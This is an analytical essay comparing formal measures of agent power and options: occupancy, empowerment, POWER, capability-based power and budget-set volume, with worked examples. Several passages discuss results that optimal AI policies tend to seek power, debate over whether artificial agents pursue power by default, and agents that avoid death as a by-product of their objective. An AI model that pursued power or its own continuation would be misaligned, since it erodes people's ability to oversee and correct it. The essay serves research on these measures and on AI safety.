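The most developed theory of this kind comes from Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much of the space of future paths as possible. A path here includes the agent's actions as well as the states of the world, and the agent's own policy helps to determine how likely each path is. At every step the agent receives a reward for doing something improbable and for having something improbable happen:

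r = −α ln π(*a* | *s*) − β ln p(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The policy π gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and p is the probability that state *s*′ follows. The weights α and β set how much the action and the next state count towards the reward. An action taken one time in eight earns 3 bits, and one taken half the time earns 1 bit. The agent can't gain by always choosing the rare action, because the action would then no longer be rare. At a single step, it does best on average by choosing all actions equally often. The average reward is α times the entropy of the action plus β times the entropy of the next state once the action is known. The agent maximises the total over the future, with a discount factor γ, slightly below one, that makes later steps count for less.

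This total is a sum of one-step entropies, as in Kappen's objection, but here it can vary from state to state, because some states offer more actions than others and some lead to places where few actions remain. Where every place offers the same actions and nothing threatens the agent, the best policy is to move at random. The objective then gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, as in the case of the particle in the box.

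Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions. Taking a path of probability *p* should earn a gain C(*p*) that varies smoothly and is larger for rarer paths. The expected gain from a two-step path should also equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. This last condition, additivity, rules out gains such as 1 − *p*. With that gain, one toss of a fair coin would earn 0.5 and two separate tosses 1, but the same two tosses counted as one path of probability one quarter would earn 0.75. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, and the logarithm is the smooth function that turns such products into sums, so the gain must be −ln *p*, up to a choice of units.

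Additivity also rules out empowerment, whose value over several steps isn't the sum of its one-step values, as the staircase light showed. Additivity is mathematically convenient because it lets standard reinforcement learning methods find the best policy. But the theorem only shows how to measure occupancy, and gives no reason to maximise it.

### Why the agent stays alive

In this theory, death is an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave. The only action left is to stay, so both entropies are zero from then on and the state has zero value. An agent that can always choose freely among nine actions gains 3.17 bits a step, or 317 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with this objective therefore avoids death, as an empowerment agent does, and looks for food if it needs food to keep moving.

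The formula for the best policy shows how an agent that seeks variety can also act decisively. When only action entropy counts, the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the value of the future it leads to. If one action leads to a future worth 10 bits more than another, after discounting, the agent takes it about a thousand times as often. The agent therefore chooses almost at random when every action leaves many future options open, but if all actions except one lead to starvation, it nearly always takes the exception. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), by Alex Kiefer, likewise attributes goal-directed behaviour to the long-term total, which keeps the agent from simply maximising entropy at each step.

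This self-protection depends on how the designer models death. If a dead agent kept its nine actions but they had no effect, its action entropy could be as high as before, and with β at zero it would have no reason to stay alive. Similarly, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that if the reward measures only how evenly the agent uses its available actions, not how many it has, the best policy is to wander at random, even if that leads to death.

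### What occupancy agents do

In most of the simulations β is zero, so the agents earn reward only for varied actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first put an occupancy agent in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner. Every step uses a unit of energy, and the agent dies when its energy runs out. The occupancy agent stores energy and then travels through all four rooms, heading straight for food when its supply is low. They compare it with an agent rewarded mainly for staying alive, adding enough random actions to the second agent's behaviour that both have the same average lifespan. The comparison agent spends most of its time near one food source. An agent that only moves at random starves before it has seen much of the grid.

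In another grid, a mouse has to avoid a cat while collecting food. The occupancy mouse lures the cat around an obstacle, which leaves the food unguarded, and it goes clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive goes clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. The occupancy mouse runs from the cat when it has plenty of energy, but risks being caught when it is starving.

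The occupancy objective differs most clearly from the causal entropic force in the task with a pole on a cart. In this version the agent dies if the pole tilts more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches the edge. The occupancy agent keeps swinging the pole from side to side, which the researchers call dancing. An agent rewarded for surviving and one that seeks empowerment both hold the pole nearly upright. Like the hiker at the summit, the empowerment agent stays where many futures are available but doesn't keep using them as the occupancy agent does. A simulated four-legged robot with the occupancy objective also learned to walk, jump and spin, with death defined as its body touching the ground or rising too high.

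One experiment uses both kinds of entropy. An agent can open or close a fence that confines a randomly moving pet, whose position counts as part of the agent's state. The fence is open about half the time when β is zero, and almost all the time when both weights are one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some variety in its own actions so that the pet has more room. But the formula rewards the pet's movement only because it is unpredictable, and the agent would get the same kind of reward from a randomly flickering lamp behind a shutter.

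### The coin nobody controls

The flickering lamp shows how these objectives differ from empowerment. Compare three rooms, each with a lamp. In one, the agent has a reliable switch. In another, a coin toss sets the lamp at every step and the agent has nothing to press. In the last, a coin toss again sets the lamp, but the agent has two buttons that do nothing. If it uses the switch positions or buttons equally often, and α is one, each step earns the following number of bits:

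| Objective | Reliable switch | Coin toss, nothing to press | Coin toss, two useless buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the lamp's path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occupancy, actions only (β = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occupancy, actions and states (β = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occupancy with a penalty for chance (β = −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Path entropy, like any entropy, counts random variation in full, while empowerment counts only variation the agent controls. A volatile share price would therefore raise path entropy even for an agent that couldn't trade. The occupancy agent with β at zero ignores random outcomes but still gives full credit for pressing buttons that do nothing, because it counts the variety of its actions and not their effects. This makes it even easier to distract than an empowerment agent, which can be distracted only by things its actions change, such as a dial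 it can turn.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require β to be non-negative, but they note that a negative value would reward predictable results and so approximate empowerment. The approximation fails if two buttons both turn the lamp on, because the agent would still earn one bit for choosing between them.

With β above zero, an occupancy agent can be drawn to pure noise. In one test, an agent in one of the four rooms jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. Agents spent more time in that room as β increased, but less as they looked further ahead, because they couldn't reliably reach food from a room where they didn't control their movements. The objective has no penalty for noise itself, so looking further ahead keeps an agent away only when the noise puts its food supply at risk.

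### Three agents in a food-gathering world

In September 2026, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compared occupancy and empowerment with active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reach the states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. One of the paper's two authors, Moreno-Bote, is a proponent of occupancy.

The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy, loses one at each step, gains 15 when it finds food and dies at zero. At each step, a full source has a one in five chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can see whether a source has food only when standing on it, and otherwise relies on a belief it updates from experience. The active-inference agent prefers not to die but is otherwise indifferent to its position and energy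 level. A setting called the inverse temperature, *d*, controls how consistently it takes the action it judges best.

The occupancy agent used both food sources in 94 per cent of its runs. It roamed when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. At *d* = 0.8, the active-inference agent lived about as long as the occupancy agent and varied its actions about as much, but it moved around less. It made 3.8 trips between the two sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. It spent 41 per cent of its time standing on food and 22 per cent two or more steps away from food, compared with 26 and 42 per cent for the occupancy agent.

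At *d* = 10, the active-inference agent stayed at one source 99.8 per cent of the time and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. At *d* = 0.5, it ranged across nearly the whole grid but survived for an average of only 539 steps. No setting matched the occupancy agent's combination of lifespan and coverage of the grid. That combination is an advantage if the agent is meant to move around, though coverage is close to what the occupancy agent is built to maximise. Active inference with a high *d* survived much longer.

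The paper points out that the occupancy agent needed no tuning, whereas the active-inference agent depends on *d* and on the penalty for death. The researchers set that penalty at 100, rather than the roughly 1,382 implied by the agent's stated preferences, because the higher value made the agent live longer but move around much less. The occupancy agent also depends on choices, including the value of β, the discount factor and the rule that a dead agent has only one action.

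The empowerment agent went to one food source and stayed nearby, much like the active-inference agent. But it looked only five steps ahead, while the discount factor gave the other two agents an effective horizon of about a hundred steps. The two food sources are eight steps apart, so an empowerment agent at one of them could not take the other into account. The researchers left out a ten-step version because it would have taken too much computation. The result shows a practical limitation of empowerment, but not how an agent that maximised it over a longer horizon would behave.

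## Power as the ability to reach many possible goals

Empowerment and path occupancy count what could happen, whether or not anyone would want it. Other measures take a large set of possible goals and assess how well an agent could pursue each one from its present state. Hardly any human goal involves setting 412 of the useless dial in the corridor, so these measures can ignore it. Researchers call this ability to achieve a wide range of goals power. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs reduce it because they hinder most.

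### POWER: what the best plan would earn on average

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. The optimal value V\*(s, γ) for that function is the largest total reward an agent could expect from state *s* onwards, with later steps discounted by γ. Averaging over a distribution D of reward functions gives the measure they write in capitals:

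POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over D of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step by dividing it by the sum of the weights on the later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which equals γ / (1 − γ). That sum grows without limit as γ approaches one, but dividing by it keeps POWER between 0 and 1 if every reward is between 0 and 1.

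Suppose each state gets its own random reward, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The highest of *n* such rewards is on average *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. With these rewards, three small worlds built like the ones in the paper give the following results.

- An agent in a pit can never leave. It collects the pit's reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2.
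- An agent in one of two connected rooms can stay in either. It goes to the better one and remains there, so its POWER is 2/3.
- An agent in a room with a freezing balcony can stay in the room or step outside, but from the balcony it must come straight back. If the room is the better place, the agent can simply stay there, but if the balcony is better, it can be there only on every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

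Empowerment over the final state can't distinguish the last two worlds, because in both the agent could be in either of two places after any number of steps, which gives 1 bit at every horizon. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can depend on an arbitrary choice of horizon. For example, if an agent must move at every step between a hub and one of three stations, it can reach three places from the hub in an odd number of steps but only the hub in an even number. Its empowerment at the hub therefore alternates between 1.58 bits and 0 as the horizon grows. POWER averages over all later steps and converges to 0.625 as γ approaches one. Turner and colleagues accept that counting whole paths might repair empowerment, and doing so does distinguish the two rooms from the balcony, since the rooms allow four two-step paths and the balcony allows three.

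In the five-cell corridor, patience affects POWER in the same way that a long horizon affects empowerment. With γ close to zero, only the next step matters, and POWER is 2/3 in an end cell and 3/4 in the others. With γ close to one, it is 5/6 everywhere, because the agent can walk to the best cell and stay. Doubling the number of reachable outcomes adds one bit to empowerment, but an agent that maximises POWER gains little from the doubling if it already has many options. Going from two outcomes to four raises POWER from 0.67 to 0.80, while going from a thousand to two thousand raises it by only 0.0005.

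POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Buying the right lottery ticket would make you rich, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win if you don't know which ticket that is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows about. Their example has five possible endings. With the random rewards above, an agent that knows nothing scores 1/2, one that can find three of the endings scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6.

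### Capability-based power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a simpler kind of goal, which the agent either attains or doesn't. A goal *g* is a set of states, such as all those in which the agent has a cup of tea. The agent's capability C(s, g) is 1 if *s* already belongs to the set. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability in the next state, and it is zero if the world ends with the goal unmet. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.9, a goal that the agent is certain to attain in two steps has a capability of 0.81. Power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

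I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

An agent that can immediately and with certainty attain any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the sum inside the logarithm as the effective number of goals a person can achieve.

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. Compare a state that offers two goals for certain with one that offers five goals, each with a 60 per cent chance if the agent pursues it. With ζ at 1, the second state has more power, 1.58 bits against 1. With ζ at 2, each uncertain goal counts for only 0.36, and the second state drops to 0.85 bits. A lamp with two goals, "on" and "off", and no discounting shows how the measure differs from empowerment:

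| Lamp | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Always on, no switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set by a coin toss, no switch | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two states ranks higher, so the formula must raise each capability to a fixed exponent, ζ. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase the total, so ζ must be above 1. Power must also add up across unrelated worlds, which is why the formula takes a logarithm. If the agent has separate goals in two such worlds, the capabilities multiply, so the sums multiply too, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

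The conditions don't determine ζ exactly. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person who can choose any of *k* outcomes scores log₂ *k*, and ζ = 2 makes the score −log₂ *k* when chance picks evenly among them whatever the person does. This convention is reasonable, but someone who cared more or less about reliability could choose another value and rank some states differently.

Capability, unlike POWER, depends on a model of how the agent actually behaves when it has a goal, including its mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model of such errors, a person who picks the right item from a menu of two 95 per cent of the time does so 53 per cent of the time with 19 items and 17 per cent with 100. With ζ at 2, the menu of 19 gives 2.40 bits of power, about the most this person could get from a menu of any length, and the menu of 100 gives 1.51. Empowerment would rate the longer menu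 higher, at 6.64 bits.

Discounting also makes power vary along the corridor, even when the agent can reach every cell from anywhere. If each cell is a goal, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2, power is 1.78 bits in an end cell, 1.93 in the next and 1.98 in the centre. The agent prefers the centre because it can reach the other cells sooner from there.

### A chain from capability to empowerment

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how the two families fit together. They consider a person who has one of *N* possible goals, all equally likely as far as an observer knows. The person acts in a way that depends on the goal, and the observer then sees the path the world takes. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that path, or how many bits the observer learns about what the person wanted. It can't exceed log₂ *N*, the observer's uncertainty at the start. The result is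 a chain of four quantities:

floor from capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

The inequality on the right is the easiest to see. Directed information measures only the influence of the person's actions on the path. Closed-loop empowerment over the whole path is the most directed information that any way of behaving could produce, so it is at least as large as the amount produced by pursuing one's goals.

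The middle inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the path can't carry more information about the goal than the actions put into it. It may carry less, because some of the actions' influence on the path can come from randomness in the person's behaviour that is unrelated to the goal, such as trying things out. If the person always acts the same way for a given goal and history, the two quantities are equal.

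For the inequality on the left, imagine that the observer guesses the goal by looking at which one the path satisfied. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when a guess is right at least a fraction *c* of the time. The power formula supplies such a fraction, *c* = 2^I / *N*, and the floor is

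B = log₂ *N* − h(*c*) − (1 − *c*) log₂(*N* − 1)

where h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *c*. If *c* is below 1/*N*, no better than guessing blindly, the floor is zero. For the switch that fails one time in ten, with ζ at 1, *c* is 0.9 and the floor is 0.53 bits. There all four quantities are equal, so the chain can be exact from end to end.

The floor rises with power and reaches log₂ *N* when a person can attain every goal for certain. This floor applies only when no path satisfies more than one goal, which is rarely true of human wishes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another floor for overlapping goals, using only the average rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing and the average number of goals a path satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are ten goals, a path satisfies two of them on average, and people succeed 90 per cent of the time.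 Goal revelation is then at least 1.65 of a possible 3.32 bits. If they succeed only 20 per cent of the time, as they would by chance, the floor is zero.

### Two ways to score well and get nothing

The chain does not guarantee the converse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct one example of a state with high empowerment and no goal revelation, and another of a state with high goal revelation and no capability.

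In the first example, a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, and each of the four possible goals is to reach a different room. There is also a board of seven toggle switches that do nothing else. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work, and the person has three steps. If the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths and 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, the person can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never, which gives 13 paths and 3.70 bits.

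Empowerment is therefore 5.30 bits higher with the board than with the doors, and the gap grows with time. Over a hundred steps, the board would give 300 bits and the doors 8.6. But when the doors are locked, trying them does nothing, whichever room the person wants to reach, so the observer learns nothing and every capability is zero. With working doors, the observer learns the full 2 bits and every capability is 1. This is the same problem as the useless dial, except that here the distraction also leaves the person unable to get anything they might want.

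The other example is a vending machine that sells tea and coffee. It delivers the drink the customer wants nine times in ten, and otherwise returns the coins. An observer learns 0.9 bits about what the customer wanted, because a drink reveals it and returned coins give no information. Now somebody swaps the wires behind the buttons. A customer who wants tea presses the same button as before and gets coffee nine times in ten. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but both capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. If the machine always delivered a drink, goal revelation would be 1 bit, its maximum, with either wiring, even though nobody would get the right drink with the wires swapped.

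Mutual information depends only on whether different goals lead to different results, so swapping the results around never changes it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had found a one-step case, in which randomly permuting the keys of an assistive interface left the information from the user's commands unchanged. The drinks example assumes that customers keep pressing the same buttons, but those who notice the swap can press the other button and get their drink. Capability-based power reflects the harm only if the model of the customers is right about whether they have noticed.

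### How often the measures agree

Both examples are built to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random worlds of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions leading to five outcomes, with probabilities drawn at random. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the desired one. Each trial lasted a single step, and ζ and γ were both 1.

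The chain held in all 50,000 states. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274, so the floor guaranteed by capability was a little over half of what an observer could learn about the goal. An observer who could always identify the goal would have learned 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall, 1.69 bits, came from the noisy results of actions. Another 0.14 bits was lost because two goals had the same best action in a third of the states.

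The measures often disagreed about which of a world's 50 states was best. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same state in 57.8 per cent of worlds, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. The floor always rises with capability-based power in these worlds, so goal revelation and capability-based power also agreed in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, though the paper likens these rates to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly between states that both ranked near the top. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Across all pairs of states, empowerment and goal revelation gave the same order about 88 per cent of the time, and empowerment and the floor about 79 per cent.

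An agent that used empowerment as a stand-in for capability would therefore usually do well in worlds like these. But these worlds make agreement more likely, because every outcome is a possible goal and no action is wired to the wrong outcome. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. Empowerment and goal revelation ordered about 93 per cent of pairs the same way with three outcomes and four actions, but only 85 per cent with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments are far larger and contain many things that no one wants to control.

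### Who chooses the goals

Goal-based measures, unlike empowerment, require someone to choose which goals to include and how much weight to give each. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends heavily on this choice. If the distribution over reward functions contains only one that rewards being in the pit, the pit has the highest POWER of any state. They respond by considering every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, which leads to their theorems that most goals favour states with more options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that showing power would help with many goals does not show that agents will pursue it.

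A goal-based measure ignores trivial differences between states only if the person who wrote the reward distribution left them out, so a measure can treat every state alike and still not be neutral. Suppose the thousand-setting dial is back in the end cell of the corridor, and each combination of position and setting has its own random reward. With γ close to zero, POWER is 0.999 at the dial and at most 0.75 everywhere else, so the agent goes to the dial, as an empowerment agent would. If the rewards depend only on the agent's position, the dial adds nothing to POWER.

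Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines what it means to know nothing about an agent's goals. Swapping the values of any two outcomes should leave the probabilities unchanged, and no assignment of values should be impossible. These assumptions still require a list of outcomes. Suppose one street has a café with eight kinds of tea, and another has a library and a swimming pool. The first street gives 3 bits of power if each tea is a separate goal, but 0 if "drink tea" is a single goal, while the second gives 1 bit either way. Tarsney also proves that, even when the list is fixed, some options can't be ranked by power unless we know more about what the agent wants.

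Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals is open to errors and manipulation, because one goal may appear in many more variations than another. They suggest instead making every possible continuation of the present a goal, so that no one has to write a list. But capability-based power ranked the working doors above the toggle board because the list contained only the four rooms. With every continuation as a goal, no discounting, and a person who can carry out any of these continuations, the toggle board gives 9.2 bits of power and the doors only 4.

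There are better-grounded ways to set the weights. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that doesn't yet know its real reward function but will learn it later. Until then, its best policy balances average reward against POWER, and the balance depends on how likely the agent is to learn the real function at each step. The distribution then describes the designer's actual uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest that an AI system could weight people's possible goals by what it has learned about them, and update the weights as it learns more. It would then become more like an ordinary assistant, and if all the weight ended up on one goal, maximising power would be the same as pursuing that goal.

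## Wealth as a measure of options

If one agent can do everything another can and more, it does at least as well on any list of goals, so the choice of goals and weights matters least in that case. The best argument for treating wealth as a measure of options relies on this kind of comparison. In his essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross writes that wealth is "arguably just a measure of freedom", and he builds on this claim without arguing for it. He expects machines that seek freedom to go into financial trading, because markets tend to move wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones, and he suggests that governments could narrow the resulting gap with progressive "intelligence taxes".

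### What a budget can buy

In economics, a buyer's budget set is all the combinations of goods they can afford. If rice is £2 a kilo and oil is £5 a litre, a buyer with £100 can have 50 kilos of rice, 20 litres of oil, or any mixture that costs no more than £100. A buyer with £200 can have all of those combinations and many others. Any measure that rises with every added option therefore ranks the richer buyer higher, whatever else it takes into account. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a survey of this literature, Foster (2010) questions whether adding even a bad option increases freedom. But few people would say that an added option reduces freedom, so the richer buyer still ranks at least as high.

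Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) accepts that a budget set plausibly expresses how free a consumer is, but notes that standard economic theory values the set only by the bundle the consumer picks. On that view, removing all the other bundles would leave the consumer just as well off. Sen disagrees, because someone who fasts with food in the house is doing something different from someone who has nothing to eat. He also cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought that a person who can't afford something lacks power, not freedom. That dispute is mostly about words, since a lack of money can rule out a future option as firmly as a locked door can.

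So far this gives only a ranking. To find out how much wealth adds, one can measure the size of the budget set. On a graph with rice on one axis and oil on the other, the set for £100 is a triangle with sides of 50 and 20 and an area of 500. For £200 both sides double, and the area is 2,000. For *k* goods with prices p₁ to p_k and wealth W, the volume is

V = W^k / (k! × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The buyer could get W/p₁ of one good, or W/p₂ of another, and so on. Multiplying these amounts gives the volume of a box, and the budget set fills 1/k! of it, which is half of a rectangle or a sixth of a three-dimensional box. Taking logarithms gives

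log₂ V = k log₂ W − log₂(k! × p₁ × … × p_k)

The last term doesn't depend on wealth, so the size of the set in bits is *k* times log-wealth plus a constant. Doubling a buyer's wealth therefore adds *k* bits.

If an agent can buy any affordable bundle within its horizon, and its sensor distinguishes quantities that differ by some small fixed amount, the number of bundles it can tell apart is roughly proportional to V. Its empowerment therefore also grows as *k* times log-wealth.

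The derivation is only an illustration. It assumes that the agent can spend all its wealth at once, at prices that stay the same however much it buys, and that rich and poor can buy the same *k* goods in quantities as small as they like. If the shop sells only whole kilos and litres, a buyer with £6 has 5 possible bundles, including buying nothing, and a buyer with £12 has 13, so doubling the money adds 1.38 bits instead of 2. Going from £100 to £200 raises the count from 541 to 2,081, which adds 1.94 bits, so the formula works well for larger sums. With no money, the buyer still has the empty bundle, which gives 0 bits, whereas the formula gives minus infinity, and this difference affects how strongly an agent should avoid losing everything.

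The number of goods is also a matter of choice. If white and brown rice count as separate goods, *k* rises from 2 to 3 and doubling one's wealth adds 3 bits. An agent choosing between more money and the thousand-setting dial in the corridor, which provides about 10 bits, could therefore prefer either, depending on how finely the shop's stock is divided into goods.

Economists disagree about volume as a measure of freedom. Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, derived it from three axioms. Under monotonicity, a larger budget set ranks higher. Under invariance to scale, the ranking stays the same if rice is weighed in pounds instead of kilos. Under symmetry, two sets that are mirror images, with the goods swapped, rank equally. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, object to symmetry because a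 person who cares more about one good than the other would not rank the mirror images equally.

In *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, Kolm disputes "one and a half" of Xu's axioms and proposes measuring how far the buyer can afford to go along a fixed line from the origin. This amounts to counting how many standard baskets the money buys. If a basket holds a kilo of rice and a litre of oil, £100 buys 14.3 baskets and £200 buys 28.6, so Kolm's measure is proportional to wealth. Kolm and Xu agree about who is freer when prices are fixed, but they can disagree when prices change. If rice falls to £1 and oil rises to £10, Xu's area for £100 is still 500, but the number of baskets drops to 9.1. *On the volume-ranking of opportunity sets in economic environments* (2009) extends the volume measure to budget sets of almost any shape, and concludes that only "quite unusual conditions" would justify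 using it to rank freedom.

### When two options are nearly the same

Volume treats a bundle with 412 grams of rice and one with 413 as separate options. Economists met this problem in its simplest form when they tried to rank short lists of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three conditions:

1. All sets with only one option rank equally, because they offer no choice.
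2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which ranks higher.

Together these conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options. For example, tea alone and coffee alone rank equally, and they still rank equally when juice is added to both. Swapping one drink at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally, and each extra drink then makes a set rank higher.

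Pattanaik and Xu called this principle naive and took their result as a reason to give up one of the conditions. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) retells their example. Under the conditions, a person who can travel only by train is as free as one who can travel only by blue car. If each also gets a red car, they must still be equally free, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. Foster traces the problem to the condition that all single options rank equally. Keeping that condition and weakening the other two until hardly anyone would object to them leaves only measures that count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. With a ceiling of a thousand bundles, such a measure gives the shopper with £200 the same score as a billionaire.

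Pattanaik and Xu later suggested grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees replies that similarity comes in degrees. A blue train and a red bus differ less than a blue train and a glass of red wine, but each pair would count as two groups. He tried a rule under which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest existing one, but this led to a contradiction. For example, a traveller offered only a one-week holiday in Greece and a traveller offered only a four-week one are equally free. If both are then offered three weeks, the first becomes freer, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. If both are next offered two weeks, the first stays ahead, because two weeks is one week from the nearest option each already has. But if the two-week offer had come before the three-week one, the second traveller would have ended up freer, even though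 each traveller's final options are the same in either order. Van Hees found similar contradictions when he measured the distance to the furthest option, though he mentions other theories of diversity that avoid them.

The log-wealth formula also depends on this question. Suppose two amounts of rice count as different only if one is at least 10 per cent larger than the other. There are 73 distinguishable amounts between one gram and 1,000, and 80 between one gram and 2,000. For someone who buys only rice, doubling the budget from the price of 1,000 grams to that of 2,000 therefore adds 0.13 bits instead of 1, and each further doubling adds less. People notice proportional differences more readily than absolute ones, so this way of counting is at least as natural as the one that gives log-wealth.

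### How good the options are

Fayard and colleagues also want a measure to reflect quality. Adding the option of hopping to work on one leg, they note, does nothing for someone who can already walk there. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare and take the region of everything no better than some available option. They then add up a weight over that region, and the weight depends on how much the person values each point. With two dimensions, value equal to the sum of the scores, and three possible weights, their example gives these totals:

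| Options available | Weight = value | Weight = value squared | Weight = square root of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option, scoring 10 and 3 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| Eight options, from 1 and 8 to 8 and 1 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| Two options, scoring 2 and 10, and 5 and 5 | 210 | 1,476 | 83.5 |

Each set ranks first under one of the weights. None of the three regions contains another, so the ranking depends on how much the person values one excellent option compared with a spread of decent ones. This problem doesn't arise for two shoppers with different amounts of money in the same shop, because the richer one can buy everything the poorer one can.

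Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, looks at someone who chooses a set of options now and one item from it later. A person who knows exactly what they will want judges a set by its best item, so combining two sets is never better than having the better one. Kreps allows the combination to be better than both. Given a further condition about when extra options stop being useful, such a person behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes, and values a set A at

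V(A) = Σ π(t) × (the largest u(x, t) for any x in A)

Here t is a possible future taste, π(t) is its probability, and u(x, t) is how much the person would then like item x. Suppose you are equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow, and the drink you want will be worth 10 to you and the other one 4. A café that serves only tea is worth 7, one that serves both is worth 10, and one that serves two identical teas is worth 7. Duplicates therefore add no value, and no measure of similarity is needed to identify them. The formula is also close to POWER, with possible future tastes in place of reward functions. Foster notes that a related measure by Kenneth Arrow can reduce to counting options if every order of preference is equally likely, so counting is most defensible for an agent that has no idea what it will want.

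Businesses face a similar question when they decide whether to invest now or later. In 1977 the economist Stewart Myers called such opportunities "real options", which resemble financial options but concern things such as factories and mines. Suppose a company can build a factory for £100 million, now or in a year. By then it will know whether the factory is worth £180 million or £60 million, which are equally likely. Building now gains £20 million on average. If the company waits, it can build only in the good case and gain £80 million half the time, or £40 million on average, ignoring interest and a year's lost output. Being able to wait is therefore worth £20 million. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel calculated in 1986 that, on reasonable assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

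Market prices can include this kind of flexibility. The company's £100 million in cash and its right to build later are together worth £140 million to a buyer who understands the situation. But wealth includes only the flexibility that somebody could sell, and a person can't sell their freedom to change career. Waiting is valuable here only because the company will learn something and then act on it. If no news were coming, the year's delay would be worth nothing, but an agent that simply counted its possible futures would still have a reason not to build.

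### Where wealth and options come apart

Illiquid assets take time to sell, which breaks the assumption that the agent can spend all its wealth at once. The number of options that a given amount of wealth provides then depends on the time horizon. Suppose two people each have £500,000, but one has it all in the bank while the other has £5,000 in the bank and a house worth £495,000. If they can buy only rice and oil, and have a week to do it, the homeowner has 13.3 bits less under the formula. If they have a year, the homeowner can sell the house, and with selling costs of 3 per cent the gap shrinks to less than 0.1 bits.

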